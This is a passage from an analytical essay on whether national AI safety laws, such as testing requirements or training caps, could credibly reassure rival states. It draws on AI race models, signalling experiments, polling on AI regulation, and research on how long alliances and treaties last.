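A testing law is as weak a signal here as in Kydd's game, because its costs are a mix of sunk and installment costs, which companies pay whether or not their government later dominates anyone. A rule that slows AI development is different because it can change whether a state gains a decisive advantage at all. Patell and Guest's definition of restraint leaves this out, covering only how a state would behave once it had the advantage, but their game is easy to extend. Suppose a cap on training large models lowers A's chance of a decisive advantage from 80% to 30%. B's expected loss from waiting falls from 24 to 9, and it no longer wants to attack. An aggressive A would accept the cap too,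 because it would prefer a 30% chance of domination to being attacked. B therefore learns nothing about A's intentions from the cap, but it has no reason to attack if it believes the cap is real and will last.

In this example the cap has to be severe, because cutting A's chance from 80% to 40% would still leave B better off attacking. The game also assumes that B can only attack or wait. If B is developing its own AI, a cap on A gives B a chance to get ahead.

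### When caution invites a sprint

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of an AI race. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. If the winner chose safety *s*, the AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone. A team values its own safe win at 1 and a rival's safe win at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

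When two teams know each other's capabilities, the highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken is its lead divided by the enmity between the teams, *e*, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose the lead is 0.4 and enmity is 0.8, which gives a safety level of 0.5. If the leader chose 0.9 instead, the laggard could overtake it with a safety level just under 0.5. Overtaking would be worth almost 0.5 to the laggard, while staying behind would be worth only 0.9 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.18, so the laggard would overtake. If the leader chooses 0.5, the laggard has to cut its own safety to just under 0.1 to overtake, and gains nothing by it.

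A leader in this model can therefore be careful if it is far enough ahead, or if its rival wouldn't much mind losing. If enmity were 0.4 instead of 0.8, the same lead would allow complete safety. A believable promise not to dominate would presumably reduce enmity, because coming second would be less frightening. So a state that wants room for caution at home has a reason to reassure its rivals about what it would do if it won.

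In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), two governments face a simpler choice between pausing and racing towards AI far beyond human ability. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but if it wins by racing, there is a 15% chance (loosely based on surveys of researchers) that humans lose control of the AI. The harm from losing control can exceed the value of winning. The results below come from putting numbers into the paper's formulas, assuming that the winner takes everything and luck matters moderately.

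| Cost of losing control (a safe win is worth 1) | Equal rivals | One state has a 73% chance of winning if both do the same |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Both race | Both race |
| 1 | Either both race or both pause | The leader pauses and the laggard races |
| 2 | Either both race or both pause | Both pause |
| 4 | Both pause | Both pause |

The last column shows that when the cost is 2, the leader wants to pause whatever the laggard does, and the laggard's best reply is to pause too. When the cost is 1, the leader still wants to pause, but the laggard takes the chance to overtake. The same pause by the leader can therefore have opposite effects, depending on how bad the laggard thinks a loss of control would be.

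Under some conditions, each of two equal rivals would pause if it expected the other to. A domestic rule could be useful here if it convinced the rival that the state would pause, even without proving anything about the state's motives.

Roussel and colleagues assume that both governments see losing control as equally harmful, though they acknowledge real governments might disagree. They argue that the perceived harm is rising, and cite open letters, opinion polls, an American executive order and international summits since 2023. Much of this material is American or British, so it is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders believe.

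*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a laggard will not use a risky technology before catching up if the rivalry is only moderate or if the laggard is not very capable. A leader may also be able to secure the laggard's restraint through a pact like the one modelled in *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), however, participants who were behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development, and participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices.

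Most of these models cover a single decision, whereas a state that slows down can watch its rival and speed up again. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can adjust their speed at every moment while safety research advances at a steady pace. When the more capable firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the risk is low, the firms can't sustain a slowdown. If it is high, always racing is no longer stable, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival always races. At intermediate levels of risk, racing and slowing down are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

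In one of their middle-range examples, a firm with a small lead slows to the pace of safety research, while the follower keeps racing until it catches up. If the follower then slows down too, both firms stay safe from then on. If it keeps racing, the leader has given up its lead for a brief period of safety and ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced from the start. That is a small loss for finding out how a rival will respond, although other numbers would change its size. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. But the firms in their model care only about profit, and losing a lead might frighten a government much more than a company.

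### Knowing what a rival can do, and what it is doing

Many safety rules require developers to publish test results or report them to the government, and a rival may learn from these how advanced the developers are. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, this knowledge can raise the risk of disaster. For two teams with maximum enmity and capabilities that could each be anywhere from 0 to 2, the risk is zero if nobody knows any team's capability, 33% if each team knows only its own, and 42% if everyone knows everything. With full information, a leader cuts safety whenever it sees a rival close behind. If each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams cut safety, and a weak team wins only when the other is weak too.

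Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to this model and reach a less pessimistic conclusion. They call a race decisive if a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely. When states can see each other's capabilities, some find they are far apart and compete less, while others find they are close and cut safety to win. The second effect is stronger only in very decisive races. Most other races are safer when states know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own.

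Two episodes from the 1950s illustrate this. Soviet leaders exaggerated their missile programme, hoping that the United States would give up the race. The US Air Force believed it was far behind, and the country built missiles as fast as it could. By 1961 it had learned that it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Sputnik, by contrast, was a real public demonstration by a rival only slightly ahead, and the United States launched its own satellite within four months. Both cases fit the model, but they were chosen to fit it, and fear of the Soviet Union could explain the American reaction in each.

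Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that races tend to become more dangerous as they become more decisive. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. Once the path to a bomb became clear, the work became secret and rushed. If AI develops the same way, restraint will be hardest to sustain near the end, when everyone knows what to build.

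Fudenberg and Koh view openness more favourably because they consider a different kind of information. In one version of their model, each firm sees the other's AI only when it is released. A firm can then break a mutual slowdown in secret and build a lead before its rival notices. At moderate levels of risk, the slowdown survives only if the rival would notice quickly, so both firms can benefit from letting outside evaluators follow their internal work.

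Knowing how capable a rival is can start a sprint between close competitors, while knowing whether the rival is keeping to a slowdown lets them punish cheating. A law that makes companies report on their internal models may reveal both kinds of information. A regulator could try to publish whether a company has stayed within a limit without publishing how well its models perform, though a rival would then have to trust the regulator.

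### Leading by example

The laggard's response to a pause depends on how dangerous it thinks AI is. The leading state may know more about the danger, because its laboratories build the most capable systems and are likely to see new risks first. The leading state could warn the laggard, but the laggard may suspect that the warning is meant to slow it down.

The economist Benjamin Hermalin studied a similar problem in his 1998 model of leading by example. A team leader knows better than the other members how much their effort is worth. Telling them the project is valuable does little to convince them, because the leader wants them to work hard even if it isn't. The leader can convince them by working hard first, because that effort would be wasted on a poor project.

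To apply this to AI, suppose (again with invented numbers) that pausing lowers the leading state's payoff by 4, before counting any safety benefit. If the danger is severe, its own pause brings it a benefit of 6, and a matching pause by the rival brings it another 6. If the danger is mild, each pause brings it only 1. The rival will pause if it becomes convinced that the danger is severe. A state that knows the danger is mild would gain only 2 by pausing to fool the rival, less than the 4 it would lose, so a pause is convincing evidence of severe danger, while a warning alone would be cheap talk.

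The rival has more reason for suspicion if its own pause would also give the leading state a competitive advantage worth 5. Fooling the rival is then worth 7 to the leading state, so a pause that sacrifices 4 proves nothing. To be convincing, the leading state must give up more than 7. A state that had seen a severe danger would give up as much as 17, so it can still lead by example by making this larger sacrifice. Exemptions can weaken the signal because a state that pauses its commercial laboratories but not its military ones may lose less from the pause than it gains from slowing the rival.

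Even a convincing pause may not persuade the rival to pause too. In Hermalin's model, team members share what they produce, and none of them wins by overtaking the leader. A rival state might accept that the danger was serious and still decide that the chance to overtake a paused leader was worth the risk, as the laggard does in Roussel and colleagues' model when the cost of losing control is 1.

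Evidence that an AI system is dangerous can also suggest that its developer is making progress. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The chief executive of its competitor OpenAI called the presentation "fear-based marketing". *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) begins with this episode and models a laboratory that can publish verified proof of a danger. The rival believes the proof, so rushing ahead looks riskier. But advanced projects produce dangerous findings more often, so the proof also suggests that the laboratory may be ahead, which gives the rival a reason to hurry.

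In Ding's worked example, the rival would not speed up without news, but it does after 61% of warnings. Advanced laboratories have the most to lose if the rival speeds up, and they publish less often. Among laboratories with dangerous findings, 18% of the advanced ones publish them, compared with 28% of the less advanced ones.

This partly answers the suspicion about motives. If a warning tends to make rivals speed up, a laboratory that only wanted to slow them down would do better to say nothing. The answer fails if the leader is so far ahead that rivals can't hope to catch up, because news of its progress would then discourage them. Ding shows that if a laboratory's only reward for warning is a lower risk of accidents, voluntary warnings reduce that risk overall, even though they sometimes provoke a rival. Publicity or subsidies can reverse this. When the private return from warning rises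 from 4 to 7 in the example, the rival speeds up after every warning, and warnings increase accident risk by more than they had reduced it.

In Ding's model, the reduction in accident risk is more than six times as large when laboratories can choose between a public warning and a confidential report to the people who can fix the problem. With that choice available, the rival speeds up after only 8% of public warnings. The model concerns companies, and governments may react differently. A state that reports a danger confidentially to its own defenders also gives up the chance to lead by example, because its rival doesn't see the report.

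## Experiments on whether people believe conciliatory signals

The models assume that a government correctly works out what a rival's costly action implies. Real observers may not, and this is hard to test with historical cases. Quek (2016), in *Are Costly Signals More Credible?*, points out that the effect of a costly signal is almost always mixed up with the effects of other actions. In an experiment, researchers can change only the signal. But the people judging it are usually students or members of the public, and little depends on their answers.

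### Kydd's game, played for money

Yoder and Haynes had 321 people, almost all undergraduates, play Kydd's two-round trust game in a laboratory at Purdue University. A computer paired the players at random and told each one their own type and the probability that the other player was benign (one third, one half or two thirds). The first round's stakes ranged from 0.2 to 2 times those of the second. After seeing each other's first move, players guessed the other's type, earning $0.50 if they were right, and said how confident they were. In the second round, two benign players earned $1 each if both cooperated and $0.33 each if both defected. A player who cooperated with a defector got nothing. The experiment produced 8,046 observations over 18 sessions.

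The results supported Kydd's main prediction that pairs of benign players would be most likely to cooperate in the second round after a first round with intermediate stakes. When the first round's stakes were 0.2, hostile players often cooperated too, and benign players accounted for less than 60% of all cooperative moves. At stakes of 2, benign players accounted for nearly 85%, but far fewer of them cooperated. Players' trust rose more after a cooperative move at high stakes than after one at low stakes.

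But cooperation was much rarer than the model predicts. In 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes, the model predicts that benign pairs will always cooperate in the second round. Averaged over the three levels of trust, they cooperated most often at stakes of 0.6, and then just over 40% of the time. With trust at two thirds, the highest rate was 54%. With trust at one third, benign pairs failed to cooperate 60–80% of the time, even at intermediate stakes.

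Part of the reason was that some players were more pessimistic than the evidence justified. Benign players defected in the first round 43.4% of the time when cooperating was the better choice, even given how other people actually played. For example, with trust at two thirds and stakes of 0.6, a benign player could expect to earn $0.91 by cooperating first and $0.65 by defecting. Among benign players for whom cooperation was the better choice, those who defected were also worse at judging others. They guessed the other player's type correctly 65% of the time, against 79% for those who cooperated, and their trust rose less when they saw the other player cooperate. Practice didn't change how people played. Yoder and Haynes conclude that worst-case thinking is a trait of some people, not something that international anarchy forces on everyone, as offensive realists believe. If so, the same signal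 could succeed or fail depending on who is in office in the rival country.

Kydd argued that benign states can reassure each other however little they trust each other at first. In the laboratory, players clearly did worse when trust was low. This is weaker evidence against the model than it may seem, because the model's range of suitable first steps also narrows as trust falls. The experiment didn't test levels of trust below one third, and players would presumably do worse at one tenth, where the range is much narrower.

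The players knew the exact payoffs and the exact probability of facing a hostile player, which gave them an advantage over governments. But they couldn't talk to each other, while governments can at least explain what a concession is for.

### Good news and bad news about a rival

Players in the trust game had no nationality and no history with each other. Survey experiments include both, usually by describing a real country and varying what it does.

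*The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2019) reports two such experiments with members of the American public, about the 2015 deal in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The people most likely to change their beliefs were those who needed reassurance least. The costly signals therefore widened disagreement among Americans. Kertzer and colleagues attribute this to motivated scepticism, the tendency to accept information that fits one's general outlook and find fault with information that doesn't.

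A weak signal can polarize a rival's officials even if they all reason perfectly, and motivated scepticism would make the polarization worse. In the worked example, 80% of benign governments and 60% of hostile ones would pass the testing law. A dove who starts with a 0.50 probability that the other government is benign should move to 0.57 when the law passes, while a hawk who starts at 0.10 should move to only 0.13. The gap between them grows from 0.40 to 0.44. Accepting inspection, which was ten times as likely from a benign government, would move the dove to 0.91 and the hawk to 0.53, narrowing the original gap slightly to 0.38.

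In *Quick on the Draw*, Kim (2021) compared hostile and friendly signals in a survey experiment on a representative sample of the American public. Respondents took the mobilization of a small part of a foreign army as believable evidence of hostility, but they did not see the removal of even a large part as conciliatory. Kim calls this a negativity bias.

Bias may be only part of the explanation. A state can send withdrawn troops back, and it might have withdrawn them to save money or to use them elsewhere. Mobilization has fewer innocent explanations, and mistaking an attack for an exercise could be disastrous. Declining to pass the testing law also counted for more than passing it, but Kim's result is more extreme. If officials react as the respondents did, a government that passes a strict safety law and later announces a modest military AI project could easily end up less trusted than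 before it passed the law.

Quek found in 2016 experiments that people take the signals they send more seriously than the signals they receive. A government that has fought its own technology companies for two years over a safety law may therefore overestimate the law's effect on a rival, whose analysts may give it little attention.

Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek tested one possible remedy, asking people to imagine the other side's point of view, in a 2024 survey experiment in China and the United States. They found signs of security-dilemma thinking in both publics, particularly among Chinese respondents. Taking the other side's perspective changed which policies people preferred, and often made them favour escalation. This may be because people who imagine how threatened a rival feels also conclude that the rival is about to do something dangerous.

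### Does a record of restraint help?

A single gesture may do little, but a government could also build a record of keeping its promises. In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) tested whether such a record makes new promises more believable. In March 2018 they asked a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans to act as policy advisers in an imaginary crisis set in 2025. China demands that the United States recognize its claim to the Senkaku Islands, which Japan administers and China calls the Diaoyu Islands. It threatens "active measures" if the United States refuses, and says it looks forward to peaceful relations.

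The experimenters randomly varied whether China or the United States had military superiority in the region, and whether China had kept a 2020 agreement with Vietnam over other islands or pressed Vietnam for more. Respondents then judged on five-point scales whether China would carry out its threat if refused and whether it would leave American forces alone if it got its way.

Cebul and colleagues report that a record of restraint raised the credibility of China's promise by 0.34 points, while military superiority lowered it by 0.18. The record also made respondents about 13% less willing to resist the demand, and it didn't make China's threat less believable. The two effects seemed independent, so in this scenario a strong China with a good record was more believable than a weaker one with a bad record.

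This is mildly encouraging about the power shift problem, because a good record more than made up for the distrust that greater strength caused. But that strength was a military edge in one region. A decisive advantage from AI would be much larger, and the experiment provides no evidence that a record of keeping a deal over some islands could offset the distrust such an advantage would cause.

The record also involved a bargain with another government, which China had kept when it might have demanded more. A domestic safety law doesn't create such a record by itself, because the state has promised foreigners nothing. A government could start to build one by telling its rivals in advance that it would keep the law for a certain period, and then keeping it even when that put it at a disadvantage.

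In the version without a record of restraint, China had both broken a deal and bullied a neighbour, so respondents might have been reacting to the bullying. A survey experiment in May 2024 separated the two. All 1,515 American participants read about a massive military build-up in the 2030s, by China in half the versions and by Japan in the rest. Some also learned that the build-up went against the country's earlier commitment to peace or military restraint.

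This extra information lowered China's credibility by 0.40 points on a four-point scale, and the share of people who said they would probably believe its future commitments fell by 18 percentage points. Credibility fell by 0.16 points for Japan, an American ally, and the share who would probably believe it fell by 5 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The broken promise therefore had its own effect on credibility, and the effect was larger for the rival than for the ally.

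The damage was fairly narrow, however. The experiment also asked whether respondents supported the country's change of policy, would work with its government, and trusted its government and its citizens. Across these four questions for China and Japan, only three of the eight comparisons showed a significant loss, and China didn't lose more than Japan on any question. People who doubted a country's word were often still willing to deal with it.

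The experiment found that observers penalize a state that breaks a promise of peace, which is only part of what tying hands requires. It didn't test whether a rival that expects this penalty finds the promise more believable, or whether the penalty would be large enough to matter. A penalty of 0.40 points on a survey scale is unlikely to stop a government from breaking its promise if it stands to gain the *V_D* of Patell and Guest's model.

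### Returning a favour in a trade war

Leaders also have to worry about how their own voters will react if they make the first concession to a rival. The best evidence from the United States and China concerns tariffs. In April and May 2023, researchers ran matching survey experiments with 1,913 Americans and 1,601 Chinese citizens. Everyone read about a hypothetical trade war between the two countries in 2025, in which one country removed tariffs on $100 billion of the other's goods. The other country then removed tariffs on $150 billion, $100 billion or $50 billion of goods in return, or did nothing. Respondents said whether they approved of how their own country had handled the situation.

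| The second country's response | Americans, if the US moves first | Chinese, if China moves first | Americans, if the US responds | Chinese, if China responds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removes tariffs on $150 billion | 77% | 76% | 67% | 79% |
| Removes tariffs on $100 billion | 79% | 76% | 72% | 77% |
| Removes tariffs on $50 billion | 63% | 67% | 69% | 84% |
| Does nothing | 60% | 63% | 45% | 70% |

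Making the first move was politically safer than one might expect, since 60% of Americans and 63% of Chinese respondents approved of their country's move even when the other side gave nothing back. Approval fell below half only among Americans, when China made a concession and the US government ignored it.

The results for the $50 billion response are more worrying. Neither public minded much when its own country returned half of what it had received, and Chinese approval was, if anything, higher than for an equal response. But when the other country returned half, approval dropped by 16 points in the United States and 9 in China, almost to the level for no response. Each government could therefore return less than it received without upsetting its own public, but this would upset the public in the other country. A few rounds of this might end the exchange.

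Tariff concessions can be measured in dollars, so people can see whether two of them match. If the United States capped the size of training runs, it's not obvious what an equal Chinese response would be. The same cap might hurt one country much more than the other, and each would probably overrate its own sacrifice, given the gap that Quek found between senders and receivers. The United States could then see an honest attempt at an equal response as only half of what it gave up.

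There are other reasons to be careful about applying this result to AI. Respondents read that the trade war was costly to both countries, so removing tariffs would help their own country as well as the rival. A country that capped AI would give something up, and many people would think it dangerous to do so alone. The experiment also measured approval rather than trust, and someone can approve of returning a favour while believing that the other government is hostile. In China, the researchers asked about the country's handling of the situation without mentioning its leaders, because criticism of them is politically sensitive. Chinese approval was high in every version, and it's hard to know how much of that reflects respondents' caution.

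### Would voters punish a leader for dropping AI safety rules?

Fearon's audience costs depend on voters who punish a leader for breaking a promise. Experimenters usually measure such a cost by comparing two leaders who do the same thing, only one of whom promised not to. Any difference in approval between them is the audience cost.

The results for promises of peace are mixed. In one American experiment, people disapproved more of a president who entered a conflict after promising to stay out. A second experiment, by Quek, also found that people punish a leader who breaks a commitment to peace. But a replication of the first experiment, published in 2023, found no such effect. The punishment may depend on the time and the circumstances, so a rival government can't be sure it will happen.

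Polls on AI rules measure how many people want the rules, not whether people believe conciliatory signals. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes a survey of 2,702 registered American voters by the polling firm Change Research in April 2026. A majority preferred stricter regulation even when told that this might give China the lead in AI. Republicans were less keen than Democrats and independents, but more of them favoured regulation than opposed it. In the firm's March 2025 survey of 2,299 voters, a majority supported stricter rules even if the rules made American companies less competitive. Most also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's AI development.

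Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a June survey of 3,488 adults, 43% of whom said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI. Another 34% called it somewhat important, and 22% called it not too important or not at all important. Counting people who lean towards each party, 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats called it extremely or very important. That share was more than twice as high among people aged 65 and over as among those under 30.

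None of these results shows how voters would respond to a president who dropped a safety rule, let alone one who had promised China to keep it. People can like a rule without noticing its repeal, and most have other issues to vote on. Popular support could still make it hard for a leader to repeal a rule, even if voters don't care about the promise to China.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a president's approval falls from 50% to 42% after lifting a cap on training, and to 40% if the president had also promised China to keep the cap. The broken promise accounts for only 2 points of the 10-point drop, but Chinese officials have no reason to care how much of the drop comes from voters who feel less safe and how much from voters who dislike broken promises. This partly answers Yoder's objection that hawkish voters won't punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, since a safety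 rule also protects the voters themselves. But it applies only to rules that voters think they need for their own sake. If a cap is stricter than that in order to reassure China, only the 2-point penalty deters the president from loosening it to the level voters want.

A president who wanted to drop a rule could also use the excuse that the United States has to catch up with China first. In the Pew survey, 36% of Americans said that China was more advanced than the United States in developing AI, 12% said the reverse, and 33% weren't sure. Voters who want safety in general might well accept the excuse, especially if the president also accuses China of breaking its side of the bargain.

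Leaders can also misjudge what their voters want. In seven paired surveys between 2004 and 2024, covering 4,852 members of the foreign policy elite and 13,687 members of the American public, Kertzer and coauthors found that elites thought the public was more isolationist than it was. Such errors matter because an audience cost restrains a leader only if the leader expects it. If officials misjudge public opinion on AI as badly, they might drop a rule that voters would have defended, or keep one for fear of a backlash when voters have forgotten it.

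### Students, voters and officials

The people who would interpret a foreign AI law are intelligence analysts, ministers and heads of government, and there is some evidence that they think differently from Purdue undergraduates. Yoder and Haynes cite earlier research in which students and military officers made different choices and collected different amounts of information. Cebul and colleagues cite evidence that elites are more patient than ordinary people and better at reasoning about what an opponent will do next.

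These differences may matter less than they seem. Kertzer analysed 162 pairs of experimental treatments, each tested on both political elites and the public, and concluded that political scientists overstate the gap between the two groups. Many of the gaps in their political attitudes come from elites' personal characteristics rather than expertise in their field. Cebul and colleagues also found similar results when they repeated their analysis on the respondents who most resembled policymakers. This is somewhat reassuring, although those respondents still lacked the experience of advising a president.

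A few experiments have used real politicians. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Jonathan Renshon ran one with members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, and found that both tying hands and sinking costs affected their assessments of another country's resolve. How credible the politicians found the signals depended on their general outlook on foreign policy, not their political or military experience. This matches the pattern in the Iran experiments. But the Knesset members were judging whether a country would stand firm, which is easier to signal than conciliation, so their answers don't establish that politicians would believe a friendly gesture.

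Officials also work in groups. In a large experiment published in 2025, Carly Wayne, Kertzer and two coauthors found that groups started with higher estimates of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and then changed their minds less in response to new information. In three earlier experiments, groups were just as prone as individuals to several biases that favour hawkish choices, including devaluing an offer because an adversary made it. So committees probably don't correct the pessimism that Yoder and Haynes saw in single players, and could be worse.

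However, officials usually have more time to study a foreign law than online survey respondents do, so they might judge it more fairly. Four studies by Brian Rathbun, Caleb Pomeroy and Kertzer, one of which put participants under time pressure, suggest that people lean towards retaliation when they rely on quick intuition and towards diplomacy when they think carefully.

The amount of detail in a survey experiment also affects its results. Brutger, Kertzer and colleagues repeated a range of survey experiments with more and less detail. Whether the situation was presented as hypothetical made no substantive difference, but adding context weakened the effects of the treatments. Foreign analysts see a real safety law alongside lobbying, exemptions and the government's other actions, so it would probably change their beliefs less than a survey vignette with little context would suggest.

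### The missing experiment on AI restraint

No published experiment seems to have varied a foreign state's restraint over AI and measured what people concluded from it. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* comes closest, since its participants responded to an opponent's earlier choices, but they did so as players in a stylized race rather than as observers judging a foreign government's motives. All the evidence above on whether people believe signals comes from studies of abstract games, armies, islands and nuclear programmes.

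Researchers could fill this gap fairly easily by copying the design of the tariff experiments, telling Americans about a Chinese safety measure and Chinese respondents about an American one. Each respondent would read about a law requiring tests before release, a cap on training, a training cap that exempts the armed forces, or no new rule. Respondents would then say whether they think the other government believes AI is dangerous, will accept delay, can control its companies, and wants to dominate their country.

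If people reason as in the worked example, the testing law should clearly raise the first estimate and barely move the last. They might instead treat any safety law as a sign of goodwill, or dismiss all three measures as propaganda. The military exemption would be especially worth testing, because it is the detail most likely to undo any good impression the cap made. Former officials from both countries would be better subjects than the general public, but much harder to recruit, particularly in China.

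## Evidence on whether domestic law makes international promises last

A government can sincerely make a promise that its successor does not want to keep. Putting the promise into domestic law might help, since the successor would usually need the legislature's approval to repeal it. Political scientists have tested this idea mostly on alliances and treaties, with mixed results.

### How a law might hold a government to its word

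*Domestic institutions and the credibility of international commitment* (Cowhey, 1993) compares how the United States and Japan supported multilateral arrangements such as NATO. Few countries will offer more than token support for such an arrangement unless they expect the great powers to stick with it. Cowhey argues that this expectation depends on how a great power's politicians win elections, how its constitution divides power and how easily outsiders can follow its politics.

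Many American commitments are laws or treaties, so in Cowhey's account a major reversal needs both a new party in the White House and a new majority party in Congress. Foreign governments have studied American politics to judge whether its commitments would last. In 1944, Britain tracked opinion polls that put Midwestern approval of the United Nations at 71%. Soviet politics was too secretive for foreigners to study this way, which hurt Moscow's credibility on arms control.

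The need for domestic support also changes what a state promises. To please Congress, American negotiators weakened the International Monetary Fund's power to supervise countries' economic policies. Lisa Martin's book *Democratic Commitments* (2000) argues for involving legislatures early in international agreements, because legislators then raise their objections before the government signs and are less likely to later block the laws and budgets the agreement needs.

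A law can also give people reasons to defend it. An agency hires staff to enforce it, and companies that have paid to comply may not want new competitors to escape the expense. In 1981 the Reagan administration cancelled a rule that would have required carmakers to fit airbags or automatic seat belts. Insurance companies sued, and in 1983 the Supreme Court held that the government had not adequately explained the cancellation. The administration issued a new version of the rule the next year.

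Patell and Guest's model can show how much a statute might reduce the risk to a frightened rival. With the numbers used earlier, the rival could wait only if the probability of later domination was at most 10%. Suppose there is a 25% chance that the next election produces a president who wants to dominate. If the promise rests only on an executive order, the new president can cancel it on the first day, so the risk is 25% and the rival attacks. If it rests on a statute, the president also needs Congress to repeal it. With a 40% chance that Congress would agree, the risk falls to 0.25 × 0.40, or 10%, which is just low enough for the rival to wait. This assumes that the president would obey the statute. A statute that lets the president waive it in the national interest would protect the rival no better than the order.

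### What happens to alliances when power changes hands

Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009), in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, tested whether states are more likely to end alliances before their scheduled end dates when a new leader draws support from different parts of society than the old one. The data cover bilateral alliances between 1919 and 2001. This kind of leadership change was associated with early termination in nondemocratic states but had no effect in democracies.

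This is some evidence that American promises can outlast elections. It may apply less to a cap on AI training, because the main parties in a democracy often agree about alliances but may not agree about a cap.

In 2004, however, Erik Gartzke and Kristian Gleditsch found that democracies were less likely to help allies at war. They argued that democratic majorities shift, so a later government may not want to honour an earlier one's promise. The two results are compatible because they measure different things. A state that stays in an alliance until the end date and yet refuses to fight for its ally counts as reliable in the first test but not the second. An AI law could fail similarly if it stayed on the books but nobody enforced it.

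Gibler and Nieman, in *Taking Democratic Differences Seriously*, find that democracies are no more reliable as allies than other governments once their statistical model accounts for how states develop. They also find that alliances formed during conflicts are particularly unreliable. This could matter for AI, because governments may be most willing to promise restraint just after a frightening incident.

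Democracies may also keep more of their promises because they commit to less. In alliances signed between 1815 and 2003, democracies were more likely to accept limited obligations, such as a duty to consult an ally rather than fight for it.

The United States and China have very different political systems, which may make cooperation harder. *Domestic Political Institutions, Credible Commitments, and International Cooperation* (Leeds, 1999) combined a game-theoretic model with a large record of events between countries. Pairs of democracies and pairs of autocracies cooperated more readily than mixed pairs. Leaders in different systems vary in how well they can commit to future conduct, how much they suffer for failed policies and how easily they can adjust when circumstances change. A government that would find it hard to abandon a bargain has reason to be wary of a partner that could drop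 it quickly. However, the events date from the first decades of the Cold War, when many mixed pairs belonged to opposing blocs, which may explain part of the result.

### Whether autocrats can bind themselves

Autocrats can also suffer politically for breaking their word. In 1964 senior Soviet officials removed Nikita Khrushchev after making sure that the KGB, the secret police, was on their side. Khrushchev didn't control the KGB, and the officials' careers didn't depend on him personally. Nearly all of them kept their jobs after his removal.

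Foreign governments seem to take such differences into account. In data on military disputes between 1946 and 1999, the target of a threat had about a 27% predicted chance of responding militarily when the challenger was a stable democracy, and about the same chance when it was a single-party regime. The chance was 48% for personalist regimes, where one leader typically controls the security services and top appointments. It was almost as high for new democracies, at 44%, perhaps because outsiders couldn't yet tell whether their institutions worked.

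If China counts as a single-party regime, its leaders' threats should be about as believable as those of an elected government. But Xi Jinping has purged senior officials and generals, and in 2018 China's legislature voted 2,958 to 2 to abolish the president's term limit. A foreign analyst may well doubt that anyone in Beijing could punish Xi for breaking a promise.

The evidence on disputes concerns threats, and officials who would punish a leader for backing down from a threat against the United States might welcome the same leader breaking a promise of restraint to it. Yoder made a similar point about hawkish voters in democracies.

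### Senate treaties and the Iran deal

An American president can make an international agreement as a treaty or as an executive agreement. A treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. An executive agreement needs simple majorities in both houses of Congress, or no vote at all if the subject is within the president's own powers. Both are equally binding under international law.

Nyarko's *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* compares how long treaties and executive agreements last, using all 7,966 agreements reported in the State Department's *Treaties in Force* series from 1982 to 2012. Treaties lasted significantly longer, even after Nyarko controlled for other factors that might affect an agreement's life. Nyarko attributes this to the political burden of winning Senate approval, and argues that a president who accepts that burden signals a stronger commitment.

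This finding has two limits. First, Nyarko measures an agreement's durability by whether it stays in the series (Koremenos 2019), so an agreement that the United States routinely broke could count as durable for decades. Second, it is unclear whether Senate approval makes promises last, because presidents may seek it mainly for agreements with broad political support, which might have lasted anyway. A rival that fears the next president will withdraw needs approval itself to make withdrawal harder, and the comparison can't easily show that it does.

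The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran did not have majority support in Congress. The Obama administration treated it as a political commitment and never submitted it to the Senate as a treaty. In March 2015, four months before the deal, 47 Republican senators warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke it "with the stroke of a pen". In September, 58 of the 100 senators voted to end debate on a resolution against the deal, two short of the number needed.

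President Trump withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its limits. By November the United States had restored its sanctions without a vote in Congress. Congress had not repealed the sanctions laws, and presidents had suspended them with waivers that expired every few months. American law therefore made the deal easier to break than to keep, because Trump could bring back many of the sanctions by not renewing the waivers.

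The senators' warning was accurate, and Iran's leaders could have learned the same thing from the US Constitution. But most of Congress opposed the deal in 2015, so if Obama had needed legislative approval, there would probably have been no deal. The case therefore doesn't prove that such approval would have saved it.

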